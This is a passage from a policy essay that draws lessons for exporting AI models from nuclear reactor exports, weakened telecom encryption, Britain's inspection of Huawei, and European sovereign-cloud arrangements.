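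FANR decided for itself whether the plant could operate, rather than simply adopting Korea's approval. By its own account, it reviewed a 14,000-page application for the first unit, asked for more information about 2,000 times and conducted more than 185 inspections. It did not issue the licence until February 2020, nearly two years after the builders had finished, largely because the operator needed more time to prepare.

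The UAE itself examined the site, the design and the people who would run the plant, which is roughly what Bradford had wanted the NRC to do for the Philippines. This is localization at its best, but a health ministry buying an AI assistant for clinics usually can't afford to hire a regulator from abroad, as a government spending $20 billion can.

### Fukushima Daiichi as an imported design

General Electric supplied the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi as a complete plant, which began commercial operation in 1971. Japanese companies built some of the later units to similar General Electric designs. The original licence assumed a tsunami of about 3 metres. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded emergency generators and electrical switchgear, much of it in basements, and three reactors melted down.

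The official inquiries into the Fukushima accident mostly blamed Japanese institutions. The Japanese parliament's independent commission (2012) called the accident man-made and found that the regulator had grown too close to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant. Its chair, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, wrote that the disaster was "Made in Japan". A separate government committee described how TEPCO calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could exceed 15 metres but did not build defences against one. The IAEA's report, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015), found that nobody had systematically reassessed the plant's exposure to natural hazards during its lifetime.

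Later commentators attributed more of the accident to the supplier. A common account is that General Electric's standard layout put generators in basements because American plants have to withstand tornadoes, and that Japan copied the layout on a coast where the danger was flooding. This may well be true, but it is not a main finding of any of the three official reports.

Two facts also count against blaming the imported layout alone. TEPCO itself chose to lower the site from a bluff of about 35 metres to 10 metres above the sea. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which uses reactors of the same family and was closer to the earthquake's centre, shut down safely because the company had built it on higher ground. TEPCO also had forty years to question the assumption that came with the supplier's design.

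In the 1990s, TEPCO added air-cooled generators above ground but left the switchgear for some of them in a basement. Those generators survived the tsunami but could not deliver power to the reactors that needed it. A buyer can adapt one part of an imported system and still depend on an old assumption in another part.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare for losing large areas of a site, including their power supplies. The parliamentary commission also found that Japan's regulator learned of these measures but did not pass them on to the operators. The commission thought the accident might have been preventable if the regulator had done so and TEPCO had acted on them. The exporter's safety rules had improved, but nobody was obliged to extend the improvement to a plant it had exported decades earlier. The supplier had little financial reason to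 push for the change, because Japanese law makes the operator alone liable for nuclear damage.

### From the UAE's promise to the Saudi terms

The UAE accepted stricter non-proliferation terms than American law requires. It announced in 2008 that it would not enrich uranium or reprocess fuel at home, and its 2009 agreement with the United States made the promise binding. American officials called this the "gold standard", but in December 2013 the Obama administration said it would not require such a promise from every partner. Vietnam's 2014 agreement contains only a statement of intent.

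American negotiators were stricter with Saudi Arabia at first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports that they insisted on a binding renunciation from both Saudi Arabia and Jordan, and that talks with both stalled. The Trump administration then dropped the demand, and the two energy ministers signed an agreement in July 2026.

| | UAE (2009) | Vietnam (2014) | Saudi Arabia (signed 2026) |
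|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Banned on UAE territory | Preamble says Vietnam intends to buy its fuel abroad | Possible after a two-year joint study, if both governments agree in writing; up to 5 percent, or 20 percent after a further study |
| Additional Protocol | Required before the US licenses exports | Not a condition, though Vietnam has one in force | Not required |
| Extra inspection | Through the protocol | Through the protocol | IAEA visits at short notice, but only to sites that the agreement covers |

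Inspectors can enter the covered Saudi sites with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They may have much less access elsewhere. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, concludes from the deal's text that the arrangement would not let inspectors demand entry to an undeclared site and does not cover uranium mining that Saudi Arabia does on its own. Two side letters remain secret.

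The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the terms uphold "the highest standards of nuclear safety and nonproliferation", but the UAE's non-proliferation terms were plainly stricter. Squassoni (2026), in *The US-Saudi nuclear deal isn’t dead*, warns that the deal risks overturning fifty years of American policy.

There is a case for compromising on the gold standard. Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, written while President Biden was in office, argued that insisting on it would itself harm non-proliferation. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) records proposals to rely more on inspectors' access and on "black box" plants, whose technology the buyer cannot get at. The United States may build such an enrichment plant in Saudi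 Arabia. But proposals to accept better inspection in place of the gold standard's promise are a poor defence of an agreement that omits the Additional Protocol.

At the start of December 2026, Congress was still reviewing the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement. The Express Tribune's *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact* (2026) reports that a resolution against it was unlikely to pass both chambers. According to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), the agreement is expected to take effect later that month, though the new Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

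### Whether rival vendors weakened American conditions

Supporters of the Saudi deal argue that if the United States refuses, Russia or China will step in with fewer safeguards. Wilkey reasoned in much the same way in 1981, and the AI industry does now.

Saudi Arabia had sought bids for its first two reactors from Russia's Rosatom, the China National Nuclear Corporation, France's EDF and Korea's KEPCO. In November 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the White House said that American companies would be the kingdom's "partners of choice". That same month, the administration told Congress that the agreement would not require the Additional Protocol. The final deal calls for Westinghouse AP1000 reactors. Washington appears to have given up conditions partly to win the business.

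The argument is weaker for enrichment, the issue on which the United States conceded the most, because no rival is known to have offered more. The Arms Control Association points out that neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, though both have worked with it on other nuclear projects. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose non-binding guidelines make the Additional Protocol, or comparable arrangements with the IAEA, a condition for such sales. Rosatom also prefers contracts that include fuel for a reactor's lifetime, so it would lose money by helping customers make their own.

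Competition could still have been a cause, because a buyer with several bidders for its reactors can ask the one it prefers for a favour that none of the others would grant. But there were other motives. Saudi Arabia had wanted enrichment for years, and the Biden administration had considered offering nuclear help as part of a deal for the kingdom to recognize Israel. In 2025, Washington also dropped its opposition to enrichment by South Korea, an ally that exports reactors itself.

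The terms of an agreement also don't determine who gets the contract. The UAE accepted the strictest American terms and then bought Korean reactors. India got unusually lenient terms in 2008, and no American company has sold it a reactor since.

The Saudi agreement keeps all nine statutory conditions, so it needed no exemption, which would have required a vote in Congress. The administration instead gave up policies that earlier governments had added to Section 123, which War on the Rocks calls only the legal minimum. The Additional Protocol was in between, because the requirement is in law but the president can waive it by reporting to Congress. A defence law for 2020 bars him from sending Congress the required assessment of an agreement with a country that isn't implementing a protocol, but the bar lifts 90 days after he submits a report explaining why the deal is worthwhile. The administration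 submitted the report and dropped the requirement.

Relaxing the terms for one country may also lead to relaxing them for others. The UAE's agreement allows it to seek new terms if the United States gives another Middle Eastern state a more favourable deal. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association raises the same worry about precedent more generally in PBS's *Proposed Saudi-U.S. deal could allow uranium enrichment, arms control experts warn*.

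### What carries over to AI

Reactors stay where they are built and need fresh fuel every year or two, so an inspector can return to the same building and count the fuel, and a supplier can stop delivering it. Neither measure works for open weights. The right to demand a return gives a supplier some control over reactor fuel, but it would give none over open weights, because the buyer could send back one copy and keep another.

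Other parts of the stack are more like reactors. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can find and count, which helps explain why the published chip deals can set detailed terms for security without setting any for how models behave. A model hosted by the supplier is like reactor fuel because the supplier can cut it off.

Consent rights are a useful precedent for adapted models. American conditions still apply to nuclear material after the buyer's reactor has changed it, and a licence could likewise cover every model that a buyer derives from the original. Compliance would be harder to verify for models, because engineers can use a reactor's operating history to estimate how much plutonium it has made, but nobody outside a ministry can tell how many altered copies of a model are on its servers.

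The proposed black-box enrichment plant closely resembles a sealed AI model, which a national firm can run without being able to read its weights. The Arms Control Association doubts that the plant's technology would stay secret, because knowledge could leak during joint work or the host country could seize the plant. A leak would be worse with AI, because a thief who takes the weights has the model itself, without the construction that stolen centrifuge designs would still require.

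Reference-plant licensing could save a health ministry a lot of work if it uses a model as supplied. The ministry could rely on the supplier's tests for general abilities and focus its own on the national language, local law and the patients in its clinics. But it would need to know which parts are unchanged. A pump at Barakah works much like the same pump at Shin-Kori, whereas fine-tuning a model on medical text may also change how it answers a suicidal patient. FANR also took eighteen months to issue a construction licence, and a supplier may replace its model more than once in that time. The national AI testing bodies that some countries have set up could hire the way FANR did, but they would need to review much faster.

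Fukushima suggests that contracts should require the supplier to tell the ministry if it later discovers a jailbreak that defeats its model or changes its own rules for responding to suicidal users. The supplier can update a hosted model itself, but when the weights are already on the ministry's servers, someone must have a duty to send the warning and someone else must be ready to act on it.

The split in nuclear law between non-proliferation and safety may well carry over to AI too. A model that helps make a pathogen threatens the exporter as a bomb would, so exporters have a reason to legislate against it. A wrong answer to a nurse about an overdose is more like a reactor accident in Bataan, which the NRC could leave to the Philippines because little damage would reach the United States. But distance gives less protection from some AI failures. A poorly guarded agent in a foreign ministry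 can break into an American hospital's network as easily as a local one, so an exporter that leaves all of a model's safety to the buyer also puts its own citizens at risk.

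## Telecom exports, weakened encryption and inspection by the buyer

A telephone network depends on software that its maker keeps updating for years after the sale, so it resembles an AI system more closely than a reactor does. Telecom exports also have a long public record, so one can check whether protections lasted once the buyer was running the equipment. These protections all concern who can listen in on a network or break into it, rather than the advice a machine gives a patient, so the cases are only an analogy for a model's refusals.

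### Encryption made weak for export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of ones and zeros called bits, can read it. An eavesdropper can always try every possible key. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so shortening a key by a few bits makes this search much faster.

In the 1990s, US rules generally allowed companies to export mass-market encryption software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, while Americans could buy web browsers with 128-bit keys. A 128-bit key has 2^88 (about 3.1 × 10^26) times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so the exported encryption was that many times easier to break by trying every key.

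The table assumes a computer that tries a billion keys a second.

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds | The TETRA radio cipher TEA1, in effect |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | Software exported under the 1990s US rules |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585 years | GSM mobile phones, on paper |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years | TEA1, on paper |
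| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^22 years | Browsers sold inside the United States |

A cipher's design can weaken encryption even when the key length stays the same. GSM, the standard behind most of the world's early digital mobile phones, had two main ciphers for scrambling calls. Western European networks used A5/1, while many countries elsewhere got A5/2, which its designers had deliberately weakened for foreign customers. Both took a 64-bit key, but A5/2's design let an eavesdropper find the key without trying every possibility. In 2003 the cryptographers Elad Barkan, Eli Biham and Nathan Keller showed that A5/2 also endangered callers on networks with the stronger cipher, because a phone used the same key for both. The industry barred A5/2 from new phones in 2006, after it had put those callers at risk for years.

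The American limits caused trouble for even longer. They also restricted RSA keys, which computers use to agree on a shared secret, to 512 bits. An attacker breaks an RSA key by factoring a large number, so these keys have to be much longer than the ones in the table. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) describes such keys as strong enough for everyday use at the time but weak enough for the US government to break. The rules changed, and by 2000 browsers could use stronger encryption, according to DigiCert's *FREAK*, but many website operators never switched off the old export mode.

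In March 2015 researchers announced that an attacker could push some connections back into that mode, a weakness they named FREAK. Virus Bulletin reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, including one belonging to the US National Security Agency, which had wanted the weak keys. Threatpost put the cost of breaking a server's key at around $100. Later that year, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* described a related weakness, Logjam, and estimated from a scan of the web that it exposed connections to 7 percent of the million most popular secure websites.

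FREAK would have been hard to find by testing the parts of a system separately. Adrian (2016) explains in *A Retrospective On The Use of Export Cryptography* that programmers had implemented each cipher correctly, and that the fault came from how export and ordinary modes interacted. Some programs accepted export-grade keys they had not requested, according to CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015).

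This is good evidence for the export view's claim that defaults persist, but the default in this case was a weakness. It lasted because it kept old browsers working and nobody noticed it. People do notice a model's refusals, so the closer parallel is a special edition of a model with fewer protections, made for one group of buyers. Its settings could remain in shared software long after the supplier had forgotten why it added them.

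### TEA1 and the buyers who did not know

TETRA is a radio standard used by police forces, armies, railways, and the operators of pipelines and power grids. One of its ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but reduces it internally to 32 bits. This makes trying every possible key about 280 trillion times easier than a buyer would expect from the key's length.

The designers kept the cipher secret, so buyers could not see the reduction in key strength. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, reverse-engineered TEA1 from a commercial radio and told the Dutch authorities in December 2021. It published the weakness in July 2023, after giving users time to prepare. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reports that the firm needed about a minute on an ordinary laptop to recover a key. An attacker with the key could listen and send false messages, which matters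 most where the radios carry commands to machines.

ETSI, the European body responsible for the standard, denied that TEA1 had a backdoor and said that export rules had determined the strength of the encryption. Schneier, in *Backdoor in TETRA Police Radios*, replied that this was "the very definition of a backdoor". According to Crypto Museum, one of the developers had confirmed that the reduction was a condition of export approval. But the export rules do not explain why the weakness was concealed, because, as *Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms Episode 1* points out, an openly 32-bit key would have satisfied them too. A buyer who knew about the 32-bit key could have added a second layer of encryption or bought a different product.

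Some governments knew the encryption was weak long before most users found out in 2023. Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023) cites a leaked American cable from 2006, about an Italian sale of TETRA radios to Iran, that described the encryption as "less than 40-bits".

The policy also affected buyers it was not aimed at. *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked* reports that TEA1 is the only one of the standard's ciphers available to police and armed forces in countries that Europe considers unfriendly, such as Iran, but that operators of pipelines, railways and electric grids in the United States also use it. Replacing TEA1 isn't simple because, as an ETSI representative explains in Zetter's *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, only European public safety authorities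 may use the stronger TEA2, and export controls apply to TEA3, the other stronger cipher.

TEA1 supports the sovereignty view in one respect. An exporter may have reasons to sell a weaker product without disclosing it, so the buyer needs its own way to check. Like those radio users, a health ministry that buys access to a hosted model knows the name of the version it is using but may not know how it differs from the one sold in the supplier's home market. TEA1 is not evidence that AI suppliers are doing this. An export rule required the TETRA designers to weaken the encryption, but no published American or Chinese rule requires suppliers to weaken a model's safety training.

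### Athens and the interception software without its records

In most countries, police with a warrant can have a phone company tap a line, so makers of switches, the computers that connect calls, build in interception software. Prevelakis and Spinellis explain in *The Athens Affair* that Ericsson divided this job into two parts. A component inside the switch copied calls to a police line. An optional product, the Interception Management System, let staff enter authorized taps and recorded each one. An auditor could then compare the taps in the switch with that record.

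In early 2003, a routine upgrade from Ericsson installed the copying component on Vodafone Greece's switches, so the switches could now tap its customers. Vodafone had not bought the management system, which would have logged the taps.

In August 2004, days before the Athens Olympics, intruders installed their own software on three Vodafone switches, and in October they installed it on a fourth. The software used Ericsson's component to send copies of calls to mobile phones that the intruders controlled. They tapped about 100 people, including the prime minister, the ministers of defence, foreign affairs and justice, peace activists, and an employee of the American embassy.

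Nobody noticed until January 2005, when the intruders updated their software and accidentally blocked some text messages. Vodafone asked Ericsson to investigate, and Ericsson's engineers eventually found the equivalent of about 6,500 lines of unauthorized code.

Vodafone then made the intruders harder to catch. It removed the code on 8 March, before the police could trace the phones receiving the calls. It kept the switches' transaction logs for only five days, wiped other access records during an upgrade that July, and destroyed the visitors' books for one site under its usual retention policy. Prevelakis and Spinellis, writing in 2007, could not establish who was responsible. A Greek regulator fined Vodafone €76 million. By then the company had bought the missing interception software from Ericsson.

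The management system might not have prevented all this. Prevelakis and Spinellis say that the full product would have created an official register of tapped numbers, which an auditor could have checked. But the intruders hid their list in a separate part of the switch's memory and disguised other traces of their work, so they might have got around the register too. In *A Malfeasant Design for Lawful Interception*, Spinellis also criticizes the management system for failing to separate its parts from one another. The case still shows that a supplier can deliver a dangerous function by default and sell its controls as an extra, and that a buyer who never asked for the function may not think to buy the controls.

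The American AI exports programme allows something similar, because a buyer can order some layers of a package without the security layer. Suppose the health ministry's clinic assistant gets an update that lets administrators search patients' conversations. If the tool that records those searches is a separate product, the ministry might have the search function for years without knowing who used it.

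### The 2024 intrusions into American carriers

In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis reports how two security researchers interpreted the Athens case. Matt Blaze saw interception functions as inviting targets for abuse, which is a reason to build fewer of them. Steven Bellovin agreed but put more emphasis on keeping logs and following procedures, so his point supports guarding the functions better.

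Since 1994, the United States has required its own phone companies to build wiretapping capability into their networks. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, announced that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies. The White House later put the number at nine. The hackers stole customers' call records and got into the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information that the companies had gathered for court-ordered surveillance, which could let foreign spies warn any of their agents the FBI was watching.

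The intrusions show that an interception function can harm the country that requires it, though the networks might have been breached without one. Officials did not say that the hackers got in through the interception systems, and the hackers took much that had nothing to do with wiretaps.

This complicates the conclusion, suggested by reactor exports, that exporters take care over dangers that could reach them. The United States kept interception functions in its own networks because its police wanted them, even though the danger was obvious after Athens. An exporter may likewise sell an AI feature that it knows could be turned against it, if one of its own agencies relies on that feature. In December 2024, CISA did advise people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which keeps even the phone company from reading a message.

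### How Britain inspected Huawei

Britain chose to inspect imported equipment itself. Huawei had been supplying British networks for several years when the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff read Huawei's source code, tested its products, and examined how phone companies had deployed them.

Huawei owned the centre and agreed its annual budget, but the British government controlled the work. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, decided which products the staff examined and led the appointment of senior managers. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) reports 39 staff. They needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They reported flaws to the NCSC, the affected phone companies and Huawei at the same time, except in rare cases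 where the government wanted to protect British networks before Huawei had the details.

In 2013 a parliamentary committee was worried about this arrangement and asked for an urgent review of the centre's effectiveness, according to Cameron's (2013) statement to Parliament, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre*. The government set up the Oversight Board the next year. The head of the NCSC chaired it, a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair, and phone companies such as BT and Vodafone had seats. GCHQ had the final say in a disagreement. The government also paid the accountants Ernst & Young to check each year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering with the centre. For 2020 they found that Huawei hardware had arrived late for six of nine requests, but the board judged that the delays had not harmed the centre's work.

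The inspectors show little sign of leniency, even though their budget depends on the company they inspect. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) found the risks sufficiently mitigated, but the reports became much harsher as the inspectors learned more. The board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) offered only "limited assurance" and recorded several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues from a single year.

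### Matching the inspected code to the running software

Engineers write source code, which people can read, and a program converts it into a binary, which a machine runs. HCSEC's staff inspected source code. Unless they could build it into binaries that matched those running on the phone networks, they might have been inspecting a different program.

The inspectors first tried to match the code they were given to the code in Huawei's products in 2011. They failed because Huawei's staff in China had sent them only the parts of the code behind features that British companies had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and a way to rebuild it. By 2018 the inspectors had matched one product, but no British phone company could install that version. In 2019, when the inspection centre had been open for eight years, its report concluded that nobody could be confident that the inspected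 code was the code running in British networks.

The HCSEC Oversight Board's *annual report 2020* (2020) described somewhat better results. The inspectors had now verified eight product builds. But Huawei had produced these as a special project for Britain rather than through its normal software process, and the NCSC doubted that this would continue. Huawei promised to make matching possible for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from December 2020.

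Even a perfect match shows only that the inspectors read the right code, and that code had many faults. Huawei's programmers were ignoring the company's own rules for secure coding. In 2019, Huawei fixed a set of critical flaws but added a command that switched off other protections. Four British phone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, so the inspectors had to examine each version separately. They could not rely on inspections in other countries either, because they had no evidence that foreign networks used the same software.

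The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused them. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei argued that finding so many problems showed the centre was working properly, and the NCSC said much the same. They were right that the inspection worked, but it changed Huawei less than Britain had hoped. Huawei fixed the flaws that the inspectors reported in 2020, but the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software that year.

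HCSEC is the best evidence in these cases that a buyer can monitor an imported system after delivery. It required about forty cleared specialists, a supplier willing to share its source code, and a market that the supplier wanted to stay in. A health ministry is unlikely to have any of these. Its testers would also have to study the model's behaviour, because weights cannot be read for faults as source code can. The ministry would still need to know that its clinics are using the model that was tested. If every hospital group fine-tunes its own copy, the ministry will have the same trouble as the inspectors had with their five base stations.

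### Why Britain still excluded Huawei

In January 2020 the British government decided to let Huawei stay in the country's 5G networks, but barred it from the sensitive core and capped its share of the rest at 35 percent. Six months later the government told phone companies to buy no Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The official explanation was a change in American export rules. The inspectors had not found a Chinese backdoor in the meantime. In May 2020 the United States restricted the supply to Huawei of chips it had helped design, if the factory making them used American technology. HCSEC was already on an American sanctions list because it was part of Huawei's British company. The NCSC concluded that Huawei might no longer be able to send HCSEC the equipment and designs its inspectors needed, and that the new rule therefore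 "prevents the functioning" of Britain's strategy for managing the risk.

Huawei and the NCSC solved that problem in November 2020 by moving the centre into a separate company that was not on the list, but they could not solve the problem with the chips. Huawei would have to either fit other companies' processors into products designed for its own, or make new processors without American tools, which the NCSC thought would normally take decades. The NCSC expected the resulting equipment to have more faults, and warned that gaining confidence in it "may be impossible".

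This explanation is probably true but incomplete. The government was also under political pressure from Washington and from its own members of Parliament. The Council on Foreign Relations lists the sanctions as the first of two factors behind the reversal. Ministers had also never relied on inspection alone. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Huawei*, the government said it was confident in the centre's arrangements but recognized that the centre could not deal with every risk. According to another answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media & Sport*, the government considered possible links between Chinese companies and the Chinese state when it classed Huawei as high-risk. Inspectors who can find faults in source code still can't tell from it what a government might order a company to do years later.

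This case complicates the sovereignty view, because Britain had built its own inspectorate and a third country's export rule still disrupted the arrangement. A buyer's ability to check an AI system could likewise depend on chips or software that another state controls, whether or not the supplier can shut the system off.

City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reports that no annual report on the inspections had appeared since 2021. TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* reports that the government later ended the Oversight Board, although British networks still contained Huawei equipment, and said that "stronger departmental governance arrangements" had replaced it. Outsiders can no longer judge whether those arrangements are as good as the old ones.

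### Shared tests and the EU's rules on suppliers

Few countries could afford a centre like Britain's, and building one in each country would be wasteful. The GSMA, the mobile industry's global association, runs a shared scheme in which auditors examine how a manufacturer develops its products, and phone companies everywhere can use the result. In April 2025, auditors from the security firm atsec spent eight days examining Huawei's development process in Shenzhen. The GSMA's *NESAS audit summary* (2025) lists Huawei as compliant with requirements including source code review, security testing and software build management.

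British inspectors had faulted Huawei in some of the same areas. Huawei may have improved by the time of the GSMA audit, which took place nearly four years after the inspectors' last published report. But their repeated complaint was that Huawei's engineers did not follow its process consistently, not that it lacked one, and the audit examined a later version of that process. A shared audit can show a buyer that a manufacturer has sound methods, but not that those methods produced the software in the buyer's own network, which Britain spent a decade trying to establish. A shared test of an AI model would leave the same gap if someone altered the health ministry's copy afterwards.

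The European Union is moving toward rules that depend more on who the supplier is. Since 2020, its 5G recommendations have let each government decide which suppliers to exclude. A proposed revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act would require phone companies to remove equipment made by high-risk suppliers. The European Commission proposed giving them three years, Spain wanted four, and the European Parliament cut the period to two, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026).

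The heads of 17 European telecom operators warned that removing the equipment could disrupt services and use up money meant for building 5G and 6G networks, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026). The Chinese state owns that newspaper and has an obvious interest in the outcome, but Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026) also reported the industry's opposition.

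EU governments have since reportedly dropped the proposal's provision letting the Union officially designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Huawei would still face restrictions in critical infrastructure, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

A rule about suppliers can address a danger that no test of the product would find, such as a future order from the supplier's government. But such a rule, like the American exports programme's ownership rule for models, is a poor guide to the product's quality. A buyer who stops trusting a supplier may also depend on its equipment for some time. Even the strictest deadline under discussion in Europe would leave the equipment running for two more years.

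## Cloud sovereignty deals and the supplier's power after delivery

A supplier that runs a cloud service can close an abusive customer's account, but its home government can also order it to cut off customers who have broken no rules. European buyers have spent years trying to protect themselves from such orders, and most of their methods also make it harder for the supplier to stop abuse.

### What American law can reach

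European buyers worry most about the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed in March 2018 while Microsoft was fighting a warrant for emails it stored in Ireland. The act requires providers under US jurisdiction to comply with valid warrants for data they possess or control, wherever it is stored. A provider can ask a court to cancel a warrant that conflicts with foreign law, but the act's own procedure for this applies only to conflicts with the laws of countries that have signed an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia.

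Amazon's cloud division, AWS, plays down the danger. In the *Frequently Asked Questions* about its European cloud, AWS says that the act gives no government automatic access. It also reports that it has disclosed no business or government content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began counting in 2020. It adds that the act applies to any provider with operations or a legal presence in the United States, so a European provider with an office in New York may also be subject to it.

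Microsoft has been less reassuring. In June 2025 its executives admitted under oath to a French Senate inquiry that they could not guarantee that French citizens' data in European data centres would stay out of reach of US agencies, PPC Land reports. Anton Carniaux, the company's head of legal affairs in France, added that no such transfer had happened. The two companies' statements are compatible, because American authorities may never have obtained a European ministry's files this way even though no American company can rule it out in future.

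The CLOUD Act lets American authorities obtain customers' data but not cut off their service. Sanctions law and export controls do allow a cutoff, and storing the data in Frankfurt does little to prevent it. If a patient at a health ministry's clinic tells its AI assistant that she wants to die, the CLOUD Act threatens her privacy, and an export order could leave her without an answer.

### Three designs for a sovereign cloud

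AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from AWS's other data centres, and a German parent company with three German subsidiaries operates it. Its administrators are AWS employees who live in the EU, and AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. Customers can encrypt their data with keys that AWS cannot access.

Those keys protect stored files, but an AI model has to process a patient's message in readable form to answer it. To protect data during processing, AWS relies on its Nitro System, hardware and software designed to prevent AWS staff from seeing what a customer's machine is processing. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the design and found no mechanism that would give staff that access.

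Amazon (2026) announced that this cloud could run "indefinitely" even if it lost communication with the rest of the world. In exceptional cases, authorized employees in the EU can use a replica of the source code to maintain it. This is a serious precaution against a lost connection, but a legal order poses a different problem because Amazon still owns the German companies. Their managers must obey European law and act in the interests of the European cloud, so an American order to shut it down could put them in conflict with Amazon, and nobody knows which side would prevail.

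France prefers that a French company run the service. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards a qualification called SecNumCloud, and French law steers state bodies with especially sensitive data toward clouds that meet this kind of standard. Besides technical security, the current version requires the operator to have its headquarters in the EU. It also limits non-EU owners to 24 percent of the company each and 39 percent together. AWS's European cloud cannot qualify while Amazon owns all of it.

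American technology can still qualify if another company operates it. S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales, runs Google's cloud software and obtained the qualification in December 2025. Bleu, which belongs to Orange and Capgemini, runs Microsoft's software, and SAP's subsidiary Delos offers Microsoft's cloud to the German public sector. The local operator employs the administrators and installs the updates, but Google or Microsoft still writes them.

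A buyer can also have the whole system on its own premises with no outside connection. Google sells a version of its cloud, including its Gemini models, that never needs to connect to Google, and the German armed forces' IT company has ordered it. Other servers on a customer's premises may still be connected to the supplier. AWS Outposts, for instance, puts Amazon's equipment in the customer's own data centre but connects it to a larger AWS site.

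| | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS, Bleu or Delos | Disconnected installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the keys | Customer, if it manages its own; otherwise AWS | Customer or local operator | Buyer |
| Who employs the administrators | AWS, through a German subsidiary | Local operator | Buyer or its contractor |
| Who ships updates | AWS | Google or Microsoft writes them; the operator checks and installs them | Supplier writes them; the buyer brings them in and installs them |
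| Which law applies | EU and German law to the operating companies, US law to their owner | French or German law to the operator, US law to the technology supplier | Buyer's law on site, US export rules to the supplier's technology |
| How long it could run if cut off | Indefinitely, according to Amazon | No fixed limit, but security declines without new patches | Until a licence expires, parts fail or missing patches make it unsafe |

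The bottom row is based mostly on promises and inference, because no government has yet cut off one of these clouds. All three designs also depend on imported chips, which eventually need replacing. An AI assistant would become less safe before the hardware wore out, because people would discover new jailbreaks while its trained refusals stayed the same. Its filters would not improve either, unless the local operator knew how to retrain them.

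The designs also differ in who can stop abuse. AWS can close an account in its European cloud. At S3NS the French operator would have to do it, and in a disconnected installation only the buyer can. So the more a design shields the buyer from the American government, the less the supplier's safety staff can do about abuse. That may be fine for a health ministry with a capable local operator, but it is much worse for the people a government might use the system against.

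### The EU's cloud law is still a proposal

EU law does not yet define a sovereign cloud. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has worked for years on a certification scheme for cloud security, but the EU has not adopted it. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act, which would judge clouds by who controls them as well as by how secure they are. The act was still a proposal as of 18 November, according to the European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

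The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) gives the reasons. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70 percent of the European cloud market, and a foreign government's decision could interrupt their service. Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog by the law firm Covington, summarizes the four "assurance levels" that the act would create:

- Level 1, which almost every cloud for the public sector would need, requires the provider to keep its infrastructure and customers' data in the EU.
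- Level 2 allows foreign owners if the provider has measures to prevent them, or their government, from reading data or disrupting the service.
- Level 3 requires European ownership and control, with an exception for providers from countries that the Commission recognizes as trustworthy.
- Level 4 removes that exception and rules out foreign control over how the software develops.

AWS's European cloud looks designed for something like level 2. S3NS and Bleu might reach level 3 but would struggle to reach level 4, because American companies write their software. The United States would qualify for the exception at level 3 only if it could not compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their service. That was hard to argue even before the June order against Anthropic, which came nine days after the Commission published its proposal.

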